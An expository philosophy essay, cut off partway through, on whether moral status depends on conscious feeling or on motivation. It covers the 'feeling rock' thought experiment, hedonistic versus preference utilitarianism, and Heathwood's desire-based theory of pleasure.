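# Whether Moral Concern Should Follow Conscious Experience or Motivation

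## What is the difference between feeling and motivation, and why does it matter to ethics?

Many ethical theories hold that a person or an animal matters because of what goes on in its mind, but they disagree about which part of the mind counts. Some base moral concern on feeling, reasoning that suffering is bad and enjoyment is good, so anything that can suffer or enjoy deserves concern. Others base it on motivation, because creatures want things, pursue them, and lose out when they fail to get them. The difference seldom shows in daily life. A person in pain wants the pain to end, for example, so a painkiller both removes the feeling and satisfies the desire. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, an essay on whether to promote happiness or the satisfaction of preferences, Tomasik (2006) guesses that what he selfishly wants and what would make him feel best coincide about 90 per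 cent of the time. The dispute concerns the remaining cases, and also beings, mostly imaginary, in which feeling and wanting are completely separate.

### The parts of a burn

Someone picks up a pan by a hot handle and feels a stinging sensation in their palm. The sting is unpleasant. They want it to stop, and they let go. They also judge that something bad has happened, and perhaps say so.

A sensation, its unpleasantness, the desire for it to stop, the judgment that something is bad for you, and bodily movement do not always occur together. English uses the word "pain" for most of them, which makes them easy to confuse. Many people enjoy the burn of chilli, so the sensation can occur without the unpleasantness. A cook holding a hot pan above a child wants the sting to stop but keeps hold of the pan. A patient with a numb hand can see a blister and judge that it is bad for her without feeling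 anything. A knee jerks under a doctor's hammer without any desire to move.

Unpleasantness is much harder to separate from the desire that it stop. Could an experience be thoroughly unpleasant to someone who had no wish at all to be rid of it? Everyday language is little help, because the ordinary concept of suffering probably includes both unpleasantness and desire, as the forum essay *Pleasure and suffering are not conceptual opposites* suggests. To keep the question open, "suffering" here means experience that feels bad, whether or not the sufferer wants it to end. Suffering is *non-motivational* if it comes with no desire or disposition to end it, and pleasure is non-motivational if it comes with no desire or disposition to prolong it.

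A being has *phenomenal consciousness*, or experience for short, when there is something it is like, from the inside, to be that being. A person smelling coffee has experience, but a kidney filtering blood presumably does not. *Valence* is the good or bad character of a state, such as the pleasantness of a warm bath or the unpleasantness of a toothache. Experience need not have valence. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, the philosopher David Chalmers points out that many ordinary perceptions and thoughts seem neutral.

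A *motivational state* disposes a being to pursue, keep, avoid or end something, and it need not be felt. A driver deep in conversation who steers round a pothole was disposed to avoid it, though she may have felt nothing about it. A *desire* is a motivational state aimed at some outcome, as when someone wants a letter to arrive by Friday. On the usual account, which Chalmers accepts, a being with a desire has a goal and tends to act in ways it believes will serve that goal. Some philosophers require more, such as a tendency to feel pleased when the desire is satisfied. On that view, a machine that never felt pleased would have no desires, even if it worked hard to bring something about.

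A being has *moral status* if it matters for its own sake and not only for the sake of others. Kicking a dog wrongs the dog itself, while kicking a cup wrongs at most its owner. Chalmers calls moral status full when a being matters as much as an ordinary human and in the same way, and partial when it matters to any extent. A *welfare subject* is a being for which things can go well or badly. A mouse is one, but a laptop presumably is not, even though people say that rain is bad for laptops.

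### Four beings and four answers

A being may feel or not, and may have motivation or not. "Feels" in this table means having pleasant or unpleasant experiences.

| | Motivated | Not motivated |
|---|---|---|
| **Feels** | A human | A feeling rock |
| **Does not feel** | A motivated computer | An ordinary rock |

The feeling rock is an imagined object that does nothing. It has pleasant or unpleasant experiences but no wish to prolong or end them. The motivated computer has goals, acts on them and works around obstacles, but has no conscious experiences. Philosophers often discuss a more lifelike case of the same kind, the *zombie*, an imagined being that functions like a human but has no conscious experiences.

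Almost every theory gives moral weight to humans and none to ordinary rocks. On most views, trees, mushrooms and bacteria fall into the same category as rocks. Moore, in *Is Animal Liberation Speciesist?*, argues that water and sunlight are good for a plant much as food is good for a human, so plants have interests without feeling anything. Richard Yetter Chappell, another philosopher, replies beneath the essay that this is only a vivid way of talking about damage and function. He says that one can imagine being in the place of a pig, but a mushroom has no perspective to imagine. Moore answers that he means benefit and harm in a bare sense and takes no stance on whether a plant's benefits carry moral weight, so his argument gives little support to moral concern for plants.

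The serious disagreement is over the feeling rock and the motivated computer. A theory can extend moral concern to both, to neither, to only the rock, or to only the computer.

If moral concern follows experience, the rock counts and the computer does not. Peter Singer's work on animals is the best-known statement of this view. *All Animals Are Equal* (Singer 1986) holds that a being's suffering must count "no matter what the nature of the being", and that if a being cannot suffer or enjoy anything, there is nothing to consider. Singer had pigs and mice in mind, but his principle as worded also covers a rock that suffers. Kriegel, in *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, supports excluding things that feel nothing. It strikes him as a category mistake to say that a flower's life was good *for the flower*.

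The narrower version of this answer, *hedonic sentientism*, gives moral status to all and only the beings that can feel pleasure or displeasure. The wider version, *consciousness sentientism*, requires only experience of some kind, so it also includes Vulcans, imagined beings that are conscious and have goals but never feel anything good or bad. Chalmers leans towards the wider version. He is confident that the capacity for pleasant or unpleasant experience is enough for moral status, which would include the feeling rock, but he is unsure whether zombies should be excluded entirely.

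If motivation is what matters, the verdicts are reversed. Peter Carruthers comes close to this view. In *Sympathy and Subjectivity* (1999), he asks whether zombies would be appropriate objects of sympathy and concern. In *Suffering without Subjectivity* (2004), he argues that a being with no phenomenal consciousness could undergo harms that warrant sympathy. In one argument for this, he claims that a being that feels no disappointment when its desires go unmet would still deserve concern. He grants that many would resist this claim and that the harm involved is "extremely thin". His argument also gives no reason to exclude the feeling rock from moral concern. Excluding it requires a strict preference theory, on which a being with no preferences has nothing at stake.

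A third answer requires both feeling and motivation, which excludes the rock and the computer. Chalmers reports that Luke Roelofs defends a version of this answer, *motivational sentientism*, in reply to Chalmers's earlier work. For Roelofs, moral concern depends on motivating consciousness, meaning experience that presents its subject with reasons for action. Pleasure and pain normally qualify, and a conscious belief that something is worth doing may too. On this view, a conscious being with no motivational states does not warrant moral concern.

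The most inclusive answer is that either feeling or motivation is enough for moral concern. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) argues for a similar view, that being a welfare subject can confer moral status and that autonomy can too, even in a being that is not a welfare subject. In *Desire Fulfilment and Consciousness*, Mogensen argues that a being with no capacity for consciousness could benefit from the fulfilment of its desires, though only under restrictive conditions. But autonomy requires more than having a goal. A chess program might in some sense want to win without being autonomous, so Mogensen's view would grant moral status to some motivated computers at most.

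### From Bentham's two masters to preferences

The founders of utilitarianism, the view that acts are right so far as they bring about the most good for all affected, had little reason to separate feeling from motivation. Bentham opens *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* by calling pain and pleasure humanity's "two sovereign masters", which both show people what they ought to do and determine what they will do. Because he treats the same two feelings as the standard of value and the cause of action, his account has no obvious place for a pleasure that motivates nobody.

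When Bentham turned to animals, he relied on feelings alone. He observed that a grown horse or dog is more rational than a month-old infant, so reason cannot mark the boundary of moral concern. He also rejected speech as the boundary, and asked instead, "Can they suffer?"

In the following century, Henry Sidgwick separated the two roles of pleasure in *Methods of Ethics* (1874). He concedes that pleasure is a kind of feeling that stimulates the will to sustain or produce it, and that pain stimulates the will to remove or avert it. But he notices that talk of pleasure is ambiguous, since a man who does "as he pleases" merely does what he chooses. If "pleasant" means whatever attracts the will, then people desire what is pleasant by definition. But if pleasure is a feeling, people could desire other things too, and Sidgwick thinks that they plainly do. Hunger, for example, is an impulse to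 eat food. A gourmand also desires the pleasure of eating, and this must be a separate desire, because it leads him to work up his hunger beforehand or to restrain it so that the meal lasts.

That is a desire for something other than pleasure. Later in the book, Sidgwick asks whether pleasure is the same thing as its power to motivate, as his contemporaries Herbert Spencer and Alexander Bain had proposed. A man enjoying a warm bath is not moved to do anything. A dull, prolonged toothache can stop producing a felt urge to act and still hurt. Tickling produces a strong urge to make it stop but is hardly painful, and exciting pleasures motivate people more strongly than their pleasantness would explain.

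As Sidgwick saw, the bath and the toothache both involve a latent impulse, so neither is strictly a case of non-motivational pleasure or suffering. The bather would resist if someone tried to end the bath, and anyone with a toothache would say, if asked, that he would like to be rid of it. Tickling and excitement are stronger evidence against Bain and Spencer. They suggest that the strength of a feeling can vary separately from the strength of the impulse it produces, in which case one cannot be used to measure the other.

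Sidgwick defines pleasure as a feeling that an intelligent being, while having it, at least implicitly apprehends as desirable. He does not define it as a simple quality of feeling, like sweetness, because he can find no such quality common to everything people enjoy, from coarse bodily pleasures to refined intellectual ones. Apprehending a feeling as desirable is not the same as desiring it. Shaver (2016), in *Sidgwick on Pleasure*, takes the idea to be that a pleasure *appears* desirable, and an appearance can persist in someone who rejects it. A Stoic can feel pleasure, find that it seems worth having, and believe that this appearance is an illusion. Shaver's reading is contested. He himself shows that Sidgwick switches between "apprehended as desirable" and plain "desirable", and Roger Crisp and Thomas Hurka think Sidgwick really believed in the simple quality. If Shaver is right, Sidgwick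 loosens the tie between pleasure and action without making pleasure a bare sensation. On this account, a feeling rock could have pleasure only if its experiences struck it as worth having, which would require a fair amount of mental capacity.

Singer took up Bentham's question in the twentieth century and made the capacity to suffer a condition for having any interests at all. Singer writes that a schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against the stone's interests, because a stone cannot suffer. A mouse can, so it has an interest in not being tormented. Moore complains that Singer barely defends this condition, and the example does not establish it. The mouse can both suffer and want things, while the stone can do neither, so comparing them cannot show whether the stone lacks interests because it has no feelings or because it has no desires.

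Meanwhile, much of utilitarianism had moved from happiness to preferences. According to *hedonistic utilitarianism*, people should bring about the greatest balance of pleasure over suffering. According to *preference utilitarianism*, they should satisfy preferences, usually idealised to what a being would want if it knew more and reflected better. Tomasik mentions that preferences appeal to economists partly because choices reveal them and so make them measurable. The approach also has behind it a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Suppose that an agent ranks lotteries, each giving outcome *x*ᵢ with probability *p*ᵢ, and that the ranking meets four conditions. Then there is a function *U* such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher value of Σ *p*ᵢ*U*(*x*ᵢ). Any function *aU* + *b*, with *a* greater than zero, represents the same ranking, so the numbers have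 no natural zero or unit and do not by themselves allow comparisons between agents. They need not measure happiness in Bentham's sense either. A motivated computer whose preferences met the four conditions would have a utility function too.

Tomasik also gives a moral argument for preferences. In a universe without life, nothing matters. If one creature, Chris, then exists and cares only about building domino towers, building them is in some sense good. If Dorothy also exists and cares twice as strongly that nobody build them, her view should get twice the weight. Applying this reasoning to everyone leads to preference utilitarianism. The argument is appealing, but it relies on the word "care", which leaves open whether Chris has to feel anything. Tomasik sees this difficulty, since a thermostat set to 22.5 degrees might be said to prefer that temperature. He is willing to give its preference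 an extremely tiny weight, though he would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for thirty seconds. He also says that people who talk about preferences usually mean the desires of an agent, especially a conscious one.

Hedonistic and preference utilitarians can also disagree about ordinary people, such as a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling, or someone who refuses to enter a machine that would give him a lifetime of blissful illusion. Tomasik's most extreme case is a pig that wants to be tortured and keeps wanting it throughout the agony. A hedonist would stop the torture immediately, while a preference utilitarian has to explain why the pig's preference should not count.

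Singer moved from preference utilitarianism to hedonism. In an interview, *Twenty Questions*, he recalls that he still considered himself a preference utilitarian, with some doubts, when he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek began their book on Sidgwick. Her criticisms, which drew on Sidgwick, and her answer to the example of the bliss machine finally persuaded him to become a hedonist. His earlier position held that only beings that can suffer or enjoy have interests, and that what counts for those beings is whether they get what they want. Anyone who holds both claims has to explain why a preference matters in a creature that feels but not in one that doesn't. A hedonist doesn't have to explain this, because hedonism doesn't treat preferences as mattering in themselves.

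## Would the suffering of a rock that wanted nothing matter?

Hedonism, too, has a strange implication, that pain matters even in a being with no preferences. A rock that feels pain but wants nothing is the simplest example, but few people have settled opinions about such rocks, so it is easier to start with a person and imagine taking away their preferences.

### From a person to a rock

Ruth has a kidney stone and is in agony. She writhes and groans, and she badly wants the pain to stop. She remembers that the last hour was as bad as this one, dreads the next, and is working out how to get to hospital. Anyone who could end her pain without sacrificing anything should do so.

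Suppose a drug now paralyses Ruth. She cannot groan or reach the telephone, but the pain feels exactly as it did. Concern for her should not fall. An onlooker might pity her less because she is lying still, but he would be underestimating how much she hurts.

Next, she loses the ability to plan. This removes some harms, since the pain can no longer ruin her plans for the week. But a newborn baby can't plan either, and that doesn't justify leaving it in pain.

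Then she loses her memory and doesn't know how long the pain has lasted. Without memory or plans, she cannot dread the next hour. This removes much of what was bad about her evening, so overall concern may reasonably fall. But the pain hurts as much as before at each moment, and we should still be concerned about that. A patient who knew he would completely forget an operation would still have reason to ask for an anaesthetic.

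Finally, Ruth loses every desire about the pain. She does not want it to stop, has no urge to get away from it, and does not wish that someone would help. The pain still feels as unpleasant as ever. Philosophers disagree about whether such a pain is possible, but if it is, should concern for Ruth now fall? A strict preference utilitarian thinks it should fall to nothing, because the pain no longer frustrates any preference. A hedonist thinks it should not fall at all. Someone who thinks pain is bad both because of how it feels and because people want to be rid of it thinks concern should fall partway.

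Ruth becomes the rock if she also loses her other sensations, her thoughts and her remaining interests, and stone replaces her body. Nothing she loses here is a desire about the pain, so anyone still concerned about her has little reason to stop, unless they think, as functionalists do, that an inert lump could not feel anything.

The argument for concern about the rock can be set out as follows.

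1. Ruth's agony warrants concern for her sake, at least partly because of how it feels.
2. An experience could feel exactly like Ruth's in a being that could not move, plan or remember, and that had no desires.
3. If the way an experience feels is a reason for concern in one being, it is a reason for concern in any being whose experience feels the same.
4. So a being with such an experience would warrant concern even if it had no desires.
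5. A feeling rock in pain is a being of this kind.
6. So a feeling rock in pain would warrant concern.

The conclusion is only that the rock warrants some concern. The rock may warrant much less than Ruth did at the start, when she was also frightened, exhausted and desperate for relief.

The early steps of the story support this argument less than they seem to. Someone can agree that paralysis makes no difference and still think that the loss of desire does. A preference utilitarian can consistently accept every step up to the loss of memory and stop there, because on her view desire was the reason for concern all along. The early steps are useful because they remove everything except the feeling and the desire, so that only the desire changes at the end.

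Some philosophers dispute premise 1 because they think pain is bad only if the sufferer minds it. Premise 3 looks safer. In his 1998 dissertation, *Hedonic Value*, Stuart Rachels argues that an experience's unpleasantness is intrinsic to it, so its importance does not come from any motivation that accompanies it. A perfect duplicate of a thing shares all its intrinsic properties, so if Ruth's pain is intrinsically bad, an exact duplicate of it in a rock would be just as bad.

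But premise 3 can fail if value depends on combinations. Rachels discusses G. E. Moore's idea that the value of a whole can differ from the total value of its parts. Perhaps an unpleasant feeling together with a desire to be rid of it is a bad whole, while the same feeling alone is neither good nor bad. Then the feeling would help explain why Ruth's agony warrants concern but give no reason for concern about the rock. Taking parts away one at a time cannot rule this out, because doing so assumes that the remaining parts keep their value. Anyone who uses the argument therefore has to judge directly whether the last case still seems bad.

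### The same steps with pleasure

Tom is floating in a warm sea, blissfully happy. He doesn't need to move or plan, so he loses little if he can no longer do either. If he also loses his memory, he can't enjoy the contrast with last week at the office, but the bliss feels the same. Finally, he stops wanting the bliss to continue.

That last step is easier to imagine for Tom than for Ruth. Sidgwick's bather comes close to it. Neil Roughley points out in *Wanting and Affect* that the sight of a baby can give people a rush of warm feeling without making them want a baby, or even want to keep looking. It is much harder to imagine someone in severe pain being so placid about it.

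The moral verdict is less firm, however. Switching off a blissful rock, with no benefit to anyone, seems a pity, but not as bad as leaving another rock in agony. Many people would feel obliged not to make rocks in pain, but few would feel obliged to make blissful ones. Rachels is an exception, or close to one, since he holds that the pleasure a person would feel is a reason to create her. But even he starts from severe pain, which he thinks gives whoever feels it evidence that it is bad in some way. He then extends the claim to milder pains and to pleasures, partly by analogy.

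Some of this difference has nothing to do with desire. Many people also think that relieving agony in humans is more urgent than making humans happier, and few feel obliged to create happy humans. The comparison is also unfair because agony is more intense than the pleasure of a swim, and a rock with a slight itch would not arouse much concern either.

Desire may explain part of the difference, though. Tom would ordinarily miss his pleasure when it ended, and this may be much of what makes the loss bad for him, whereas a rock would miss nothing. Anyone who finds this plausible can still accept the argument about pain, but must then explain why the way an experience feels is enough to make pain bad but not enough to make pleasure good.

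### Lee's lonely creature and Strawson's Weather Watchers

Two published cases come close to the feeling rock. In one, Andrew Lee's *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?* (2018) describes two universes that each contain only one creature. The first creature's experience consists entirely of pain. The second is not conscious but is otherwise as similar to the first as possible.

Lee asks whether consciousness is good in itself, whatever it is like. Thomas Nagel thinks that it is, and that it can make life worth living even when the good experiences are too few to outweigh the bad. We can use Lee's two universes to measure how good it is by increasing the pain from mild until the universes seem equally good. If that happens when the pain is as bad as an intense migraine, the value of being conscious exactly offsets the badness of an intense migraine. Lee, however, finds it counterintuitive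 that being in even the mildest pain could be better than being unconscious, other things being equal.

Declan Smithies discusses the same example in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*. He thinks it wonderful that consciousness has appeared in that universe at all, but unfortunate for the creature, which would be better off unconscious or not existing. These judgments are compatible because the first is about the value of the universe and the second is about what is good for the creature. Moral concern for the creature depends on the second.

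Lee and Smithies both think that things can go badly for a being whose only experience is pain. But Lee assumes that unpleasant experience is bad in itself. He uses his example to weigh that badness against the value of consciousness, and the example gives no independent support for the assumption. He also leaves open whether the creature has desires that it does not feel. If it had an unfelt disposition to escape the pain, a preference utilitarian could explain why the pain matters. Lee's creature is a feeling rock only if we add that it has no such disposition.

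Lee (2025), in *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, goes further and argues that to be a welfare subject simply is to be conscious. The suffering rock would then be a welfare subject even if it wanted nothing. Part of his case is that some welfare questions seem out of place when asked about things that are not conscious, such as whether a houseplant has a life worth living or whether you are doing better than McDonald's. It would not be odd in the same way to ask how desirable it is to be in the position of a rock in constant pain.

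The other case comes from Galen Strawson's *Mental Reality*, which describes a race of intelligent creatures called the Weather Watchers. They spend their lives rooted to one spot and are fascinated by the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they cannot act and are not even disposed to act. One of them might long for the rain to stop and feel delighted when it does. Strawson uses them to argue against the theory that to want something is to be disposed to bring it about.

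A Weather Watcher does as little as a rock, but it wants a great deal. If it had toothache, it would want the pain to end, and a preference utilitarian could care about the pain for that reason. It resembles Ruth soon after the drug paralysed her, except that it lacks the disposition to move as well as the ability. If Strawson is right that Weather Watchers have desires, a being can have no dispositions to act and still want things, so the feeling rock has to be imagined without desires as well as without dispositions to act.

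What else the rock must lack in order to want nothing depends on what a desire is. Strawson links desire closely to pleasure and displeasure, and suggests that a reliable tendency to react with one or the other may be enough for desire. On that view, a rock that regularly reacted to heat with displeasure might count as wanting to be cool. Roughley disagrees, arguing that people may be disposed to enjoy experiences that are possible only on Alpha Centauri, but cannot want those experiences because they have no concept of them.

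For Roughley, to want something is to have an attitude that one could express by saying "Let it be the case that..." followed by what one wants. Only a being with beliefs can have this attitude, because wanting things to be a certain way requires some conception of how they are. A disposition to feel pleasure or displeasure does not require beliefs. A rock with feelings but no beliefs would therefore have no desires in Roughley's sense. It might still have something like an animal's urge to get away, which may not require beliefs, so a rock that wanted nothing would have to lack that urge as well.

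Roughley also imagines the reverse of the rock, "Disaffected Weather Watchers" who want certain weather and notice whether they get it, but never feel anything good or bad.

Strawson describes the line between beings that have experience and beings that have none as "of supreme moral importance", but doesn't argue for this. The feeling rock falls on the same side of the line as people and dogs. However, a line can be very important even if not everything on one side of it warrants concern.

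### Does the wish for relief creep back in?

A sceptic might say that nobody who pities the rock has really imagined one that wants nothing. People imagine its pain by remembering their own pains, which they wanted to stop. The memory brings back the wish for relief, so they end up pitying something that wants relief, as a person would.

In *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, Kriegel warns of a related mistake. You can perhaps try to imagine what it would be like for you to be a rock on top of Kilimanjaro, but this is not imagining what it is like for the rock. Kriegel means an ordinary rock, and he thinks that even trying to imagine its point of view is misguided. A feeling rock does have experiences to imagine, but anyone who imagines being that rock is likely to include her own desires. Asking how desirable the rock's position would be encourages this, because the person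 answering would want to get out.

Smithies finds similar mistakes in how people imagine Vulcans. They may remove bodily pleasures but forget intellectual ones, or overlook that emotions and felt desires are themselves pleasant or unpleasant. They may also picture someone whose feelings are weak, such as a person with depression, when a Vulcan has no such feelings at all. Smithies thinks these mistakes make the moral status of Vulcans seem more plausible than it should. People can make the same kinds of mistake about the rock, by leaving in some fear or picturing a patient too worn out to want much.

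The case of the worn-out patient also suggests a reply. Two patients might have pain that feels equally bad, though one is desperate for relief and the other is so exhausted that she barely wants it. If concern depended only on the strength of the wish, the exhausted patient would deserve much less concern, which seems wrong. So even if people unintentionally imagine the rock with a faint wish for relief, that wish may not be why they care.

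A preference utilitarian can answer that the exhausted patient would strongly want relief if she could think clearly, and that this idealised preference is the one that counts. The rock has no preferences to idealise, so although the comparison with the patient weakens the sceptic's explanation, it does not prove that we should still be concerned about a being with no desires at all.

Failures of imagination can also make people care too little. The word "rock" suggests something that feels nothing, and a reader who pictures a lump of granite will naturally conclude that nothing is wrong. Kriegel thinks it would be better to become a Vulcan than a zombie, but he similarly allows that this view may rest on a failure to imagine vividly enough what life without pleasant or unpleasant feelings would be like. The sceptic has given a reason to be less confident in our judgements about the rock,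 but no reason to think that its pain does not matter.

### Are opinions about feeling rocks worth anything?

Perhaps nobody should trust their reactions to such a remote case. People learn to respond to pain in humans and animals, where pain and the desire to escape it nearly always occur together, so they get little practice telling which one they are responding to. Nothing corrects them, either, if they are wrong about a rock.

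Smithies objects more specifically to examples in which people choose which beings to kill. It would be monstrous to destroy a rainforest for convenience, but he thinks a rainforest matters only because it affects other beings. Reluctance to destroy something is therefore poor evidence that it matters for its own sake. Lee's example largely avoids this problem because its universe contains only one creature, so nobody else could value or miss it.

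Lee also warns against confusing preferences with judgments of value. Many people might prefer a universe full of light to a dark one, but few would say that light is good in itself. Someone who recoils from the thought of a rock in pain should check whether she thinks the pain is bad or merely dislikes the thought.

Lee thinks that ethics can sensibly consider a feeling rock even if such a rock is impossible, provided that it is possible as far as anyone knows. For example, people can ask what would follow morally if lobsters were conscious and what would follow if they were not, even if they believe that one of these must be impossible. This defence would fail if the very concept of pain included a desire for it to end, because pain without desire would then be a contradiction, like a married bachelor.

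A defender of the argument can reply that it starts with Ruth, who plainly warrants concern, and only reaches the rock through general claims about feelings and reasons. This reply only partly succeeds. If pain might be bad only in combination with desire, thinking about Ruth's ordinary pain cannot settle whether pain without desire would be bad. The argument must therefore rely partly on reactions to the rock, which are weaker evidence than reactions to Ruth. Discarding such reactions altogether would also weaken the opposing case, since it relies on zombies and motivated computers, which are no more familiar than feeling rocks.

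### A fair version of the case

A fair version of the thought experiment should specify that the rock's experience is exactly as unpleasant as Ruth's. It should avoid words like "torment", which suggest someone struggling to get free. It also shouldn't stipulate that the experience is bad for the rock, because that is the point in dispute. Lee uses "negative" for how an experience feels and "bad" for its value.

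The rock must have no desires, felt or unfelt, about its experience or anything else, and must also lack the latent impulse that Sidgwick noticed in his bather. Even if the rock would escape if it had legs and a brain, that would not mean it wants to escape. It would then be a different kind of being, and its behaviour would reveal nothing about what the actual rock wants. Tony Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, opposes stretching the idea of a disposition in this way. If "would do it if able" were enough for a disposition, it would always make sense to say that someone with a desire has a disposition to fulfil it.

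The rock must never have had desires and must not be about to acquire any. Ruth doesn't meet these conditions even at the end of her story, because she was begging for relief an hour earlier. Some of the remaining concern for her may be respect for what she used to want.

Suppose the rock's pain serves no purpose and affects nobody else. A stranger finds two rocks that look the same, one that has always felt what Ruth felt and one that feels nothing. The stranger can press a button to end the first rock's experience without harming anyone or giving anything up. A strict preference utilitarian has to say that there is no reason to press it for the rock's sake. A hedonist has to say that there is as much reason to press it as there would be to spare Ruth an equal amount of the same feeling. It is hard to believe that pressing the button would achieve nothing, but easier to believe that it would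 achieve less than helping Ruth, who also wanted the pain to stop.

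## Can pleasure or suffering exist without any desire?

In the story about Ruth, we assumed that her pain could stay just as unpleasant after she stopped wanting it to end. Many philosophers think this is impossible. In their view, a sensation is unpleasant only because the person feeling it wants not to have it. If they are right, Ruth's pain would have stopped being unpleasant when she lost her desires about it, and a feeling rock, which wants nothing, could not exist.

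Heathwood (2007), in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, defends a careful version of this view. If he is right, hedonists and preference utilitarians disagree less than they thought, because one form of hedonism is a version of the theory that our good consists in getting what we want. But his view still allows desire without pleasure, so it does not rule out the motivated computer. It also does not imply that desires give people reasons to act. Heathwood argues elsewhere that pleasure could consist in desire, and give us reasons, even if desires as such never do.

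### What do pleasures have in common?

The simplest alternative is a *felt-quality theory*, on which an experience is pleasant or unpleasant because of how it feels, whatever attitude the subject has to it. Heathwood (2018), in *Unconscious Pleasures and Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure*, distinguishes two versions. G. E. Moore and, more recently, Ben Bramble treat pleasure as a separate sensation, which the taste of a peach can cause. C. D. Broad treated pleasantness as a general feature that many sensations share, much as red and blue are both colours. On his view, someone enjoying a peach need not feel pleasure in addition to the taste, just as someone looking at a red wall does not see a colour in addition to the red.

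Both versions allow for the feeling rock, since a being could have an experience with the right feel and no desires. But Heathwood thinks a theory of pleasure should solve two puzzles, and felt-quality theories, in his view, have trouble with both.

One problem, known as the *heterogeneity problem*, is that pleasures feel very different from one another. Derek Parfit's examples include quenching a strong thirst, hearing music, solving a hard problem, reading a tragedy, and knowing that your child is happy. He could find no distinctive quality that these experiences share, and many other philosophers, including Sidgwick, have looked for one without success.

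*Clearing our Minds for Hedonic Phenomenalism* (Buscicchi and van der Deijl-Kloeg, 2025) surveys some of the replies from defenders of felt-quality theories. Bramble answers that people are bad at observing their own experience and could easily miss a common feeling. Aaron Smuts says that what pleasures have in common is simply that they feel good. Cheong (2026) argues that the problem seems serious mainly because people assume they could isolate any common quality from the rest of the experience, as if it were another sensation. This is a good reply for Broad, who never claimed that pleasantness could be picked out on its own, but it helps Moore less if he takes pleasure to be a separate sensation.

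The other puzzle is *oppositeness*. Pleasure and pain seem to be opposites, but two sensations usually aren't. Middle C on a piano, for example, is not the opposite of F sharp on a banjo. Heathwood asks what makes pleasure and pain opposites if they are just two ways of feeling. A felt-quality theorist could reply that hot and cold feel like opposites too, and nobody explains this by what people want. She would still have to say what scale pleasure and pain lie on, and "how good it feels" is not much of an explanation.

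### Heathwood's definition

According to *attitudinal theories*, an experience is pleasant or unpleasant because of an attitude to it, such as liking or desire. Heathwood chooses desire, which he defines broadly as favouring something, or giving it a mental "thumbs up". In this sense, people can desire what they already have. A man whose dirty car is standing in the rain may want it to be there because the rain will wash it, and he need not be disposed to do anything.

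Suppose Joan gets into a warm bath and feels the warmth on her skin. Heathwood shows that it is too simple to say the warmth is a pleasure if she wants to feel it.

People sometimes want sensations that hurt. Someone cleaning a wound with alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting is still unpleasant. So if desire is what makes a sensation pleasant, the desire has to be *intrinsic*, meaning that the person wants the sensation for its own sake and not for anything it leads to or indicates.

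Joan must also want the sensation while she is feeling it. Heathwood imagines going back to a sugary cereal he loved as a child and finding it far too sweet. He had wanted that taste for its own sake, but he did not enjoy it when he tasted it again. Joan might look forward to her bath all day and be disappointed in the same way.

Even a desire held at the same time as the sensation may not be enough for pleasure. A man might wish that he were smelling roses when, without realising it, he already is. He wants a smell of that kind but has no attitude to the one he is having. The desire therefore has to be about that particular sensation. Philosophers call this a desire *de re*.

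These changes give the following definition:

> A sensation is a sensory pleasure at a given moment if and only if its subject desires at that moment, for its own sake, that this very sensation be occurring then.

Joan feels the warmth, becomes acquainted with it, and favours it for its own sake while it lasts. This is enough to make the warmth a pleasure. If she gets bored after an hour and stops favouring it, the warmth may continue, but it will no longer be pleasant.

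Similarly, Heathwood defines a sensation as unpleasant when its subject intrinsically desires that very sensation not to be occurring. He defines unpleasantness rather than pain because we want to be rid of itches and nausea without calling them painful. He imagines a torturer, Tina, who carefully avoids causing pain but makes her victims wear itchy jumpers and eat rotten food. Nobody would think that a moral rule against inflicting needless pain permits this, so Heathwood concludes that the rule was really about unpleasantness all along.

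The definition solves the heterogeneity problem because it doesn't require a massage and a cold beer to have anything in common except that someone favours each. It also explains why pleasure and unpleasantness are opposites, since pleasure involves wanting a sensation to be occurring and unpleasantness involves wanting it not to be.

Fanciullo, in *Unconscious Pleasure as Dispositional Pleasure*, thinks this leaves out a difference between wanting something and being averse to its absence. Someone who wants a delicious meal is delighted to get it and disappointed otherwise, whereas someone who is averse to missing a flight feels relief or dread. The unpleasantness of a burn seems closer to dread than to disappointment, so Fanciullo ties it to aversion. This amendment is compatible with Heathwood's view, but it complicates his solution to the second puzzle. If aversion is a separate attitude,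 not just a desire that something not happen, we still need to know what makes it the opposite of desire.

Heathwood's definition does not require Joan to want the warmth to *continue*. Richard Brandt's earlier theory did, and Heathwood thinks it fails for that reason. He cites David Perry's example of a man who enjoys the scent of flowers as he passes a garden but has no inclination to linger or come back. So even a leading desire theorist accepts that pleasure can exist without any wish to prolong it. But he denies that a being can feel pleasure if it does not favour its experience at all.

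### Does Joan want the warmth because it feels good?

The obvious objection to Heathwood's theory is that Joan seems to want the warmth because it is pleasant, rather than the warmth being pleasant because she wants it. Stuart Rachels makes the same objection about unpleasantness. People want an unpleasant experience to end because it is unpleasant, but that explanation would be circular if its unpleasantness consisted in their wanting it to end.

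Heathwood replies that this confuses two desires. Before her bath, Joan wants to get in because she expects it to be pleasant, which on his theory means she expects to favour what she feels once she is in the water. Wanting something now because you expect to favour it later is not circular. Joan may not think of pleasure in these terms, but people can also talk about numbers without knowing what numbers are.

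The objection arises again once she is in the water. Either she favours the warmth because it is already pleasant, or it is pleasant only because she favours it. Heathwood has to accept the second answer, which he admits is less intuitive, but he thinks this is only a minor drawback. If Jack did not want to be feeling the sensations of his massage, he says, they would not be pleasant, and this is not hard to believe. He finds the alternatives unattractive because they treat pleasantness either as something that cannot be explained or as a kind of value.

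The massage is a favourable example for Heathwood, though, because most of us know what it is like to go off a massage. The theory also implies that Ruth's kidney stone would not have felt bad if she had not been averse to what she was feeling, even with every sensation in her side the same. This is much harder to believe. It may still be true, since nobody has much experience of agony without aversion, but anyone who finds it incredible has a reason to doubt the theory.

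### The whining refrigerator

Bramble argues that people sometimes have unpleasant experiences without being aware of them, and that nobody can have an attitude to an experience they are unaware of. If so, people can have unpleasant experiences without being averse to them, and attitudinal theories are false.

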